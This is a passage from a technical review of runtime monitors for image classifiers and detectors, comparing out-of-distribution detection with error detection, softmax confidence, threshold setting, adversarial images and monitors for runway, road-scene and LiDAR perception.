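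The perfect detector misses only the network's errors on ordinary images. If a test contains equal numbers of ordinary and unknown-class images, and the network is wrong on a share e of the ordinary ones, the detector's recall is 1/(1 + e). Recall is therefore 93% for a network with 93% accuracy on ordinary images, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments, and 79% for one with 73% accuracy, which is typical of the CIFAR-100 networks.

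The results for brightened images depend heavily on where a researcher decides that OOD begins. We can calculate how a perfect detector of brightening would perform from the accuracies reported earlier (93.7% on the originals, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% on the brightened copies). The calculation assumes that each test mixes 10,000 originals with 10,000 brightened copies, and that the detector rejects all the copies.

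| Brightness factor | Errors on the copies | Share of all errors caught | Correct outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 8,040 |
| 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 5,520 |
| 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 3,790 |

Rejecting half the images at random would catch 50% of the errors, so the detector is useful at every level. But at factor 2 it withholds about four correct outputs for every error it stops. No level in the series is an obvious cutoff.

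Other ways of deciding which images are OOD have similar problems. Guérin and colleagues discuss an ImageNet benchmark in which two people independently judged which images were OOD, and object that images that look strange to people need not be the ones that are hard for a network. They also cite a result that new images almost never lie between the training images in a space with this many dimensions. By that standard, even the ordinary test set is outside the training data.

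### Ranking monitors by the errors they catch

Real monitors are imperfect, so a designer also needs to know which one to choose. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 scenarios: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax confidence, an energy score computed from all the network's class scores, and versions of the last two that use ReAct, a technique that first caps unusually large activations. They scored each monitor separately on detecting OOD images and on detecting the network's errors.

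The six monitors ranked differently for errors than for OOD images. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it did not stand out for OOD images. The benefit of capping activations was also easier to see for errors.

Rankings can change because scoring on errors rewards a monitor for rejecting misclassified ordinary images and accepting correctly classified altered ones, while scoring on alterations rewards the reverse. At brightness factor 3, a perfect error detector would reject 45% of the brightened copies and 6% of the originals, so its AUROC for detecting brightening would be only 0.69. A perfect brightening detector would have an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting errors.

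The experiments also led to an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Networks get a few of their own training images wrong (127 of 50,000 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10), and engineers often fit monitors to the whole training set. A handful of misclassified images can make a box much larger. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the box monitor's average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68, although a paired test found a slight but consistent drop. Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues had already built their monitors this way.

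### Setting the cut-off without knowing the threat

For the monitors that needed a cut-off, the comparison used the one that gave the best score on the test itself, which is impossible for a system in operation. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of choosing the cut-off in advance.

They used the same three datasets, the same nine OOD sets for each and four of the monitors. In each trial, one OOD set was the threat that the system would meet later. They chose the cut-off using four different collections of labelled images:

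- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine.

They also had to decide what a good cut-off should maximise. Their first choice was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 trials this led to a monitor that rejected every image. If 80% of the outputs in a collection are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. They therefore tried F1 on rebalanced collections, and also a measure called the g-mean:

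g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. There were 1,728 results in total across the two measures. Using rebalanced F1 produced stricter monitors that caught more errors, while using the g-mean produced monitors that released more correct outputs.

Cut-offs worked best when they were chosen with examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Examples of other threats did not make up for missing ones. When the threat was unknown, choosing the cut-off from ordinary images alone, using the g-mean, worked as well as or better than including examples of other threats. Adding examples of the eight other threats to examples of the right one made the cut-off worse, and with those eight included, it made no difference whether the right one was included too.

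Dang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a Mahalanobis monitor facing adversarial images. The other threats included heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong. These images spread the monitor's scores for both correct and incorrect outputs so widely that the best cut-off for the mixture of threats worked poorly on adversarial images.

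Their comparison uses average ranks and significance tests, which show that knowing the threat helps but not how many more errors it catches. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, gives a better idea of how large the problem could be. It set a cut-off on softmax confidence to reach 95% accuracy among accepted images, then applied the same cut-off to two outside datasets, JSIEC and RFMiD. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

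| Test images | Pass rate | Accuracy among passes | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 88% | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% | 10.1% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% | 19.8% |

The check rejected far more of the outside images. But the network's accuracy fell faster than the rejection rate rose, and the residual hazard roughly quadrupled on RFMiD.

### Softmax confidence against specialised checks

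Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for softmax confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that these replacements came from separate research fields, each with its own tests. In many papers on OOD detection, the stated purpose was to detect a classifier's failures, but the experiments tested only whether the method could recognise images from another dataset.

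They ran the same tests on methods from all these fields, using six datasets that included wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal), and unknown classes. The researchers scored each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all cut-offs. No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

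The table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 images. Lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unknown classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Unknown classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
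| Unknown classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance helped with two of the three sets of unknown classes and was worse on everything else. Across all six datasets, OOD methods did best on unknown classes from a very different context and lost most of their advantage when the unknown classes resembled the known ones.

ConfidNet, a method designed to predict the classifier's errors, did not generalise well either. It uses a second network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. With a convolutional classifier, it did slightly better than softmax on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (0.53% against 0.56%) but worse on ordinary wildlife photographs (14.3% against 6.2%).

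Jaeger and colleagues also found that a rounding error had worsened the baseline's results. Computers usually store confidences with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish 0.99999999 from 1. In a ten-class network, the confidence is exactly 1 whether the top score leads all the others by 20 or by 30, so the check can't rank the two cases. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published improvements over softmax may therefore have been measured against a version weakened by this rounding error.

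In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) ran a similar comparison using only images of the kind each network had trained on. They tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. None consistently beat softmax, and the main comparisons gave the same result with two other network designs. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, classified images more accurately but did not consistently improve the ranking of right and wrong outputs. The trust score did well on some datasets and badly on two where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

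Softmax was hard to beat, but not necessarily good enough. The scores had an AUROC above 0.75 for detecting errors on every dataset. But Bernhardt and colleagues report that, with a cut-off that withheld 20% of the correct outputs, a very high proportion of errors still got through on most datasets.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores using the Jaeger team's protocol. Softmax confidence and other simple functions of the class probabilities best separated right from wrong outputs on ordinary images, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They used two summary measures, including the generalized risk that Traub and colleagues prefer, so this finding doesn't rest on the older area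 measure alone.

For images from other datasets, the best score depended on the network and on how different the images were from the training data. On the convolutional network, scores based on the raw class outputs did well when the difference was small, and scores based on feature geometry did well when it was large. On the transformer, the best scores mostly measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could predict a good shortlist of scores for a new convolutional network from the geometry of its training features. But for fine-tuned transformers and a collection of ImageNet models, their shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size.

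A designer may have to give up some error detection to get better OOD detection. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews this trade-off in work on SIRC, a score that supplements softmax confidence with other information. In that work, many methods that beat softmax at detecting OOD images were worse than softmax at separating correct from incorrect outputs on familiar images.

The best recent challenge to the baseline uses SIRC's approach of adding to softmax instead of replacing it. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) first examined why feature-based checks do so poorly against the baseline. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of such a check by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the check with softmax confidence, because the check mostly measured how clearly the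 image belonged to its class, and softmax already contained that information.

They therefore removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and looked only at what remained. Their check measures the distance from the new image's remainder to that of its 100th-nearest training image in the predicted class. It then combines the two signals:

S = w ln(s₁) + (1 − w) ln(s₂),

where s₁ is the share of correctly classified validation images with softmax confidence no higher than the new image's, s₂ is the share with a larger distance, and w is a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

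On five ImageNet networks, the combination matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. This is good evidence that softmax leaves some information unused. But the gains can be very small. Two versions of one transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the version whose softmax confidence was already better gained less. Shin and Kim found the largest improvements on naturally unusual photographs, which are closer than digitally corrupted ones to what a camera records in use.

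Checks based on stability have done less well. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blur, and scored how consistent the network's label and confidence remained. On unaltered data, this score did worse on average than softmax confidence in every family of networks. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and the check took 8 to 15 times as long.

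They also explain why. Let γ be the lead of the top class score over the runner-up, and let Δ be the change in the list of scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

A lead of 4, for instance, can disappear only if the list of scores moves by at least 2.8. A stability check could therefore add information if the scores moved further for wrong outputs than for right ones with the same lead. But among images with similar leads, the size of the movement barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515). Whether a label flipped depended mostly on the lead, which the network had already computed from the original image.

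In the same experiments, many errors on a set of retinal scans persisted when the images were altered. One network classified 63% of the images correctly but kept its label in 91% of the trials with altered copies. Averaging confidence over several altered copies, instead of measuring their disagreement, did beat softmax in one family of CIFAR-10 networks (0.939 against 0.920) and tied with it in another.

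### Images altered to deceive

Softmax confidence fails badly when someone deliberately alters an image. A common attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in many small steps while keeping each pixel within a small distance of its original value. The classifier then often gives a wrong label with very high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues argue that such images need their own monitors because they are likely to fool general ones.

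On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh tested how well several scores separate attacked images from untouched ones. The table gives the AUROC for three attack budgets, measured in steps on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Score | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stability of label and confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
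| Movement of features under small changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

An AUROC near zero means that the network was almost always more confident on attacked images than on unaltered ones, so a confidence threshold would reject the unaltered images first. The stability checks that added nothing on unaltered images are useful here because the network's own scores are misleading.

Those figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the check. On four of the networks, with a budget of 4, Kalita and Singh also tried an attack that looks for images whose wrong label stays the same under the six mild changes. With a high weight on stability, the attacked images looked more stable than real ones and the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks changed the label, compared with 98% for the plain attack. With a moderate weight, 70% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67. An attacker who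 knows about the check can therefore make detection much less reliable while keeping most of the attack's success. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger versions of this attack.

The stability check also helped with accidental noise, for a similar reason. Noise made the networks overconfident, and a prediction that changed after slight blurring had probably depended on the noise. But to use this, Kalita and Singh had to fit a combination of stability and confidence to labelled examples of noisy images. When they fitted it to other kinds of corruption instead, the gain on noise was 0.002, which is another form of the threshold problem.

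### The case for detecting unknown classes

Supporters of OOD detection can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that rejecting an image is always correct when it shows something outside the network's classes, because every possible output is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. Taking another picture won't help, so the car needs a fallback that works without identifying the object.

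Critics of testing monitors against OOD labels accept those labels for images of unknown classes. Guérin and colleagues found that the perfect OOD detector had a precision of exactly 1 on these images, because a classifier is always wrong about a class it doesn't know. They recommend including such images when testing error detection. When Jaeger and colleagues test unknown classes, they exclude misclassified ordinary images from the calculation so that a method isn't penalized for missing errors it was not meant to find. They also accept OOD labels as the right target when there is no classification task, such as when a factory camera is used to detect anything abnormal.

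How much safety this provides depends on how common unknown classes are. If they make up a share q of the images and the network is wrong on a share e of the rest, a perfect detector of unknown classes catches

q / (q + (1 − q)e)

of all the errors. With e at 7%, that is 93% when half the images show unknown classes, 43% when one in twenty does, and 13% when one in a hundred does. The errors it catches may be the most dangerous ones, which would justify having it even at one in a hundred. It would still need another check alongside it for the remaining 87%.

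The reply also depends on specialised detectors being better than softmax at finding unknown classes. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence were equally good at detecting house numbers (0.89 for both), and softmax was better on CIFAR-100 images (0.85 against 0.80). The methods ranked differently in other studies. It is right to reject unknown classes, but that gives no reason to prefer one score over another, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure something other than whether an image is OOD.

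### From test sets to cameras

The results of all these experiments depend on which problems the researchers chose to test. Guérin and colleagues brightened images by a factor of three and blurred them with a radius of two, and a different factor or radius would have changed the recall and precision. Their results show that a perfect OOD detector can miss many errors, but not how many it would miss in a particular car or aircraft, whose images may change in ways that nobody tested.

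The proportions of ordinary and altered images in a benchmark matter as much as the kinds of images. A benchmark with similar numbers of each contains far more errors than a working system should produce. If a check rejects 80% of errors and 20% of correct outputs, 80% of its rejections are justified when half the outputs are wrong, but only 4% are when 1% of outputs are wrong. In the latter case, nearly all the system's fallbacks will replace outputs it could have used.

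Benchmarks also treat images as separate events. If a check misses 40% of errors and its mistakes are independent, it will miss five errors in a row about 1% of the time. But five consecutive camera frames show almost the same scene, so a check that accepts a wrong output on the first may well accept it on the rest, and the chance of missing all five could be close to 40%.

Finally, these tests leave out the consequences of a classifier's answer. They usually count all errors equally, and they drop rejected images from the calculation, even though a car would still be moving after rejecting an image.

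## Experiments with road and runway perception

Researchers who test a validity check on a detector first have to decide which outputs count as wrong, because a detector's output, unlike a classifier's label, can be partly right. A detector can find a runway but draw the box slightly too far to the left, or find nine pedestrians out of ten. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman argue in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that monitors should be studied separately for each perception task. A segmentation network, for instance, labels every pixel without regard to objects, while a detector has to locate and name each object.

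For detectors, researchers usually compare the predicted box with the true one:

overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers.

If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its overlap with the true box is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A 20% shift gives an overlap of 0.67, which counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5 but not under a threshold of 0.7.

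### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the stricter threshold because a landing aircraft needs accurate positions. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew any box that did not match it. Even this standard allows a box to be shifted sideways by 17 pixels on a runway 100 pixels wide.

Their detector was a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all taken from inside the approach cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Three checks guarded it:

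- the ODD rule, which tests whether the aircraft is within the cone;
- the check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges;
- a box monitor on the detector's last layer, fitted only to correct detections.

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The error rates in the table are calculated from the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost that Dario and colleagues report for each check. For example, the ODD rule had a safety gain of 0.046 and an availability cost of 0.159, so it rejected 20.5% of the images (0.046 + 0.159). The detector was wrong on 22.4% of those rejected images (0.046 ÷ 0.205).

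| Check | Images rejected | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD rule | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% | 23% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 20% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% | 48% |

The two checks that don't use the network caught barely more errors than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. The ODD rule rejected about 453 images, and the network was wrong on 102 of them, compared with about 92 expected from random rejection. The image-statistic check caught 91 errors, compared with 85 expected at random. The number caught at random would typically vary by seven or eight, so neither difference is good evidence that these checks can recognise errors. The check on internal features did clearly better, catching 88 errors among 234 rejected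 images when 47 would be expected at random, but it still let through four out of five errors.

The detector did almost as well outside the ODD rule's cone as inside it, which is surprising because it had trained only on images from inside. When Torens and colleagues tested their drone, accuracy was much better inside the limits, but they had deliberately flown far outside them. The benefit of an ODD rule depends on how quickly the network's performance drops beyond the boundary, and it does not seem to drop sharply at the boundary of this cone.

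Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement each other, because the safety gain of a combination comes close to the sum of the separate gains. Random rejection would show the same pattern. Three independent checks that rejected inputs at random, at the same rates as the real ones, would together achieve about 85% of the sum of their separate gains, compared with 76% for the real checks. All three real checks together caught about 32 more errors than random rejection at the same overall rate, while the internal-feature check alone caught 41 more than random rejection at its own rate. On ordinary images, adding the other two checks increased the number of rejections without targeting errors any better.

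The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Each image shows one runway, so the reported recall of 0.781 implies that the detector failed on at least 21.9% of images, more than the published 20.2%. The discrepancy is too small to change the comparison between checks.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then made 15 altered copies of the test set, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD rule could not detect the corruption. The table shows how the image-statistic check performed on some of these sets. Its last three columns are again derived from the published figures.

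| Test set | Detector wrong | Images rejected | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 22.3% | 25.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 29.7% | 22.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 30.9% | 40.6% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 81.6% | no images |

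In strong fog, the check caught 96% of the detector's errors, but it rejected 95% of the images, and the detector was right on 71% of those it rejected. In mild fog, the check did slightly worse than chance, since the detector was wrong more often on accepted images than on rejected ones. The same happened in six of the nine corrupted sets where the check accepted more than a few images. In the six corrupted sets outside those nine, it rejected all or almost all images.

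The check does predict errors when the sets are mixed, but only because it rejects more images under conditions that hurt the detector, such as heavy noise. Suppose a test contains the ordinary set and all 15 corrupted ones in equal parts. The check rejects 72% of the images, and the detector is wrong on 44.5% of those and 28.8% of the rest. The gain over random rejection is 0.031. The formula given earlier attributes +0.033 of this to differences between the sets and −0.002 to differences within them, so overall the check does not help pick out the images within a set that the detector gets wrong.

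The internal-feature check shows a different pattern. In strong fog it rejected 17% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 47% of those, compared with 26% of the images it accepted. But in medium noise the detector was wrong on only 20% of the rejected images and 69% of the accepted ones. This may be because the monitor examines the features of each box that the detector draws. If noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, which is the most serious error, there may be no features to reject.

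Dario and colleagues defend the image-statistic check by arguing that a high rejection rate is acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. They could add that their ODD excludes fog, and that an image check, unlike the position rule, can enforce this limit.

The defence works for fog, but most of the check's rejections would happen in good weather. If 1% of images showed strong fog and the rest were ordinary, about 95% of the rejected images would be ordinary ones, where the check is little better than rejecting images at random. Rare conditions also contribute few errors for the check to catch. Dario and colleagues accept that the loss of availability is still too large for safety-critical use with any of the checks.

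### Familiarity scores from foundation models

Brightness and edges are poor indicators of what an image contains, so a check based on a fuller description of the image might work better. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a huge and varied collection of images. It converts an image into an encoding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that reflects both content and appearance. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four families of these models as input checks for cars.

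The procedure needs no access to the car's own perception network. First, the engineer encodes every image in that network's training set. Next, the engineer fits a description of how the encodings are distributed. At run time, the check encodes the new image and scores how well it fits. The simplest score compares the new encoding f with the average training encoding f̄:

score = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖).

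The cosine similarity between an image's encoding and the average training encoding is 1 if the two point in the same direction and lower otherwise. It takes little computation once the model has encoded the image, but a single average can't describe a training set that contains several kinds of scene. A Gaussian mixture handles this by fitting several bell-shaped clusters to the encodings.

The most flexible method was a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation g. After the transformation, the training encodings should look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution N. The score is then the density

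p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J|,

where J contains the derivatives of g and its determinant corrects for stretching. If g doubles distances along one dimension and leaves the others alone, for example, the correction is a factor of 2.

This is still a density, like those that were higher for house numbers than for familiar photographs, but the flow measures it over encodings instead of pixels. It worked well on most of the tests. The best combination separated ordinary German street scenes from scenes with unexpected objects on the road with an AUROC of 0.95. Energy and entropy, two common checks on the segmentation network's own output scores, reached 0.50 and 0.60. The best combination was worse at detecting real rain than artificial raindrops. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it accepted almost no images with artificial raindrops on the lens but 35% of images taken in rainy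 weather.

Those figures all concern unfamiliarity. To find out whether the score also tracked errors, Keser and colleagues took three segmentation networks trained on the German scenes and ran them on images from Indian roads. They ranked the images by familiarity and kept only the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the networks' mean overlap, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions for each object class, averaged over classes.

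| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Every network did better as the selection became stricter. Keeping a random quarter of the images would have left the figures roughly unchanged, so the score carries some information about errors, though how much is harder to judge. If the measure were a simple average over images, ResNet-50's mean overlap would be about 41.7% on the 75% of images that the strictest selection discards, compared with 49.4% on those it keeps. That is a modest difference for discarding three quarters of the data. The average also can't show whether the score separates good images from bad ones on the same kind of road or mostly separates quiet roads from crowded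 ones.

The result also depends on the measure. Keser and colleagues also report mean accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes. Unlike overlap, mean accuracy does not directly penalise a network for giving a class's label to pixels from other classes. Going from the most familiar half to the most familiar quarter raised overlap for all three networks but slightly lowered mean accuracy for two.

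A car using the threshold from the detection tests would not have obtained these improvements, because the check would have rejected essentially all of the Indian images, including the best quarter. To accept that quarter, an engineer would have to lower the threshold for Indian roads, which requires knowing in advance that the car will drive there and that the lower scores are tolerable.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

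A familiarity score contains no information about which images the network got wrong. An alternative is to run the network on labelled images, record how well it did on each, and train a second model to predict that result. This approach predates most deep-learning perception. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduced a monitor called ALERT, which took only the image as input and used 14 kinds of general features, such as colour, texture and the arrangement of lines.

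Zhang and colleagues answer the objection that anyone who can predict a system's errors should use that knowledge to build a better system. Knowing that a segmentation is wrong reveals little about which of the countless others is right. A monitor can also use information that the system ignores. Their monitor, ALERT, used the whole image, for example, while their segmentation software worked from small patches. ALERT predicted errors better than chance in their tests, but the systems' own confidence scores often predicted them better, and adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone.

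They also showed how much the apparent value of a monitor depends on the standard of correctness. Their scoring rule gave 1 point for a right output, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no output. They set the standard so that 65% of outputs counted as right. A system that always answers then earns 0.65 − 0.175 = 0.475 points per image, and a perfect monitor would raise that to 0.65. Under a stricter standard that 35% of outputs met, a perfect monitor would raise the same system's score fourteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.35.

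*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a drone flying through a forest with a single forward camera. The drone's software estimated depth from the video and used it to judge which of 78 possible paths would hit a tree. The monitor, a neural network followed by a simple regression, received the image and the motion between frames. It learned to predict the share of paths that the software had judged correctly. A stereo camera provided the right answers for training, so no one had to label the 50,000 images by hand.

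The monitor's warnings predicted depth errors better than the software's own uncertainty did. In flight, it flagged overexposed images, sudden rotations and open ground. The fallback suited these failures because the drone moved sideways without rotating, so that the next images would be taken under different conditions. Like the image-statistic check on the runway detector, this monitor used only the input, but it had learned in training which inputs led to errors.

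In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) used the detector's internal features instead. Their detector identified people and cars in two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD. For each image they computed the mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects, locates them badly or reports ones that aren't there. They counted an image as a failure if its mAP was below a chosen threshold. The monitor learned to predict failures from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the detector's last convolutional layer. They trained it on images that the detector had not been trained on, where the detector's errors are more representative of its errors in use.

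The table gives the AUROC for identifying failures of the larger of the two detectors. The monitor in the middle column used features from a separate network that was trained to recognise places and took only the image as input.

| Trained on, tested on | Detector's features | Separate network's features | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, KITTI | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.358 |
| BDD, BDD | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.665 |
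| KITTI, BDD | 0.825 | 0.637 | 0.710 |
| BDD, KITTI | 0.587 | 0.493 | 0.566 |

When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the image-only monitor performed nearly as well as the one with access to the detector. By the same measure, the image-statistic check on the runway detector scores about 0.51 on ordinary images. The two results are not directly comparable because the datasets and definitions differ, but an input-only check seems to have much to gain from learning about past errors. Some of that gain may still come from recognizing harder conditions rather than predicting errors within a condition, since the flagged frames include night, rain and cluttered streets.

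The monitor did not always distinguish failures from good frames well on new roads. When trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, it flagged 81% of the failures, more than in either same-dataset test with this detector, but its AUROC was only 0.587. If the ROC curve was concave, as is usual, the monitor must also have flagged at least 64% of the good frames to reach that rate.

### Missed objects in LiDAR data

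A recent monitor for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, shows that the task remains difficult. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict whether a detector had missed an object. Confidence predicts such errors poorly because a missed object may produce no detection, and so no confidence score to check. They also suspected that failures develop gradually, for instance when a pedestrian disappears behind a van, so their monitor uses several frames.

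For each channel in two early blocks of the detector, TRIM computes five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The blocks have 128 and 256 channels, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network uses the numbers from four successive frames, half a second apart, to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame. The network takes 0.159 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

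A frame counted as an error if any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide had no detection of the right class within 3 metres of its centre. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.3%) were errors. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, only slightly better than the 0.686 that the same monitor reached with a single frame.

The following table shows what an AUROC of 0.704 means for a car. Yatbaz and colleagues report the share of good frames rejected at each level of recall, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares and the error rate.

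| Error frames caught | Good frames rejected | Pass rate | Error rate among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 32% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 21% | 3.6% |

The monitor can cut the error rate from 15.3% to 3.6%, which is evidence that its score predicts errors, but the car would have to discard four out of every five frames. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a low-compute signal to combine with other evidence, not a safety mechanism in its own right. They tested it with one detector on one dataset.

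TRIM also predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones (AUROC 0.697), and only slightly less well at one and a half seconds (0.687). It might detect failures before they start. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that persistent errors may contribute to this result, since the detector often misses the same object in consecutive frames. A monitor that detects difficult stretches of road would also produce the same result.

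### What counts as an error

In the TRIM experiment, the detector's highest confidence in a frame did worse than chance at identifying error frames, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because error frames tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one confident detection more likely. In Rahman and colleagues' data, errors were instead associated with fewer confident detections. They tried using a high number of confident detections as a warning sign, on the theory that crowded scenes are harder, but its AUROC on KITTI was only 0.110 with the larger detector. Reversing the rule, so that few confident detections trigger the warning, gives 0.890, better than the trained monitor's 0.846.

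The two definitions of failure can explain much of this contrast. Suppose a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. If a frame counts as an error whenever the detector misses any object, the error rate is 5% for frames with one object and 40% for frames with ten. If a frame counts as an error only when the detector misses at least half of the objects, the rate is still 5% with one object but less than 0.01% with ten. A monitor could therefore score well under either definition just by estimating how many objects are in view, even though the detector is equally good in both kinds of frame.

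*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) describes a monitor that predicts the detector's mAP over a sliding window of images, because judging each frame separately can raise unnecessary alarms. This average is useful for deciding whether a car should slow down for the next few minutes, but it barely changes if the detector misses one pedestrian in one frame.

The results also depend on the matching rule. When Yatbaz and colleagues varied the permitted distance between 1 and 4 metres, stricter limits raised TRIM's AUROC but left its false-alarm rate at 95% recall roughly the same. Judged by AUROC alone, the monitor appears better at catching small position errors, but this would make little difference in a car that needs high recall.

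The choice of definition has its largest effect when researchers count only dangerous errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor that learns readable rules from a detector's past errors. Each rule describes a typical set of conditions, such as a clear night on a city street with low contrast, and predicts whether the detector will miss something. An image belongs to a rule to the degree

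μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is its distance from the typical conditions and σ is the spread of the images that formed the rule. At a distance of σ, for instance, the degree is 0.5. Training produced ten rules, two of which predicted unreliable detection. Engineers can read such rules and turn them into a written ODD, which they can't do with 1,920 neuron statistics.

The researchers scored the monitor twice on the same driving images. When any missed object counted as an error, the detector was wrong on about 41% of the images. The monitor rejected 3.2% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 55% of those. This is somewhat better than rejecting images at random, but the monitor caught only about 4% of the errors. The comparison with other monitors is unreliable because the sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for all of them, but it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475 in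 the published table.

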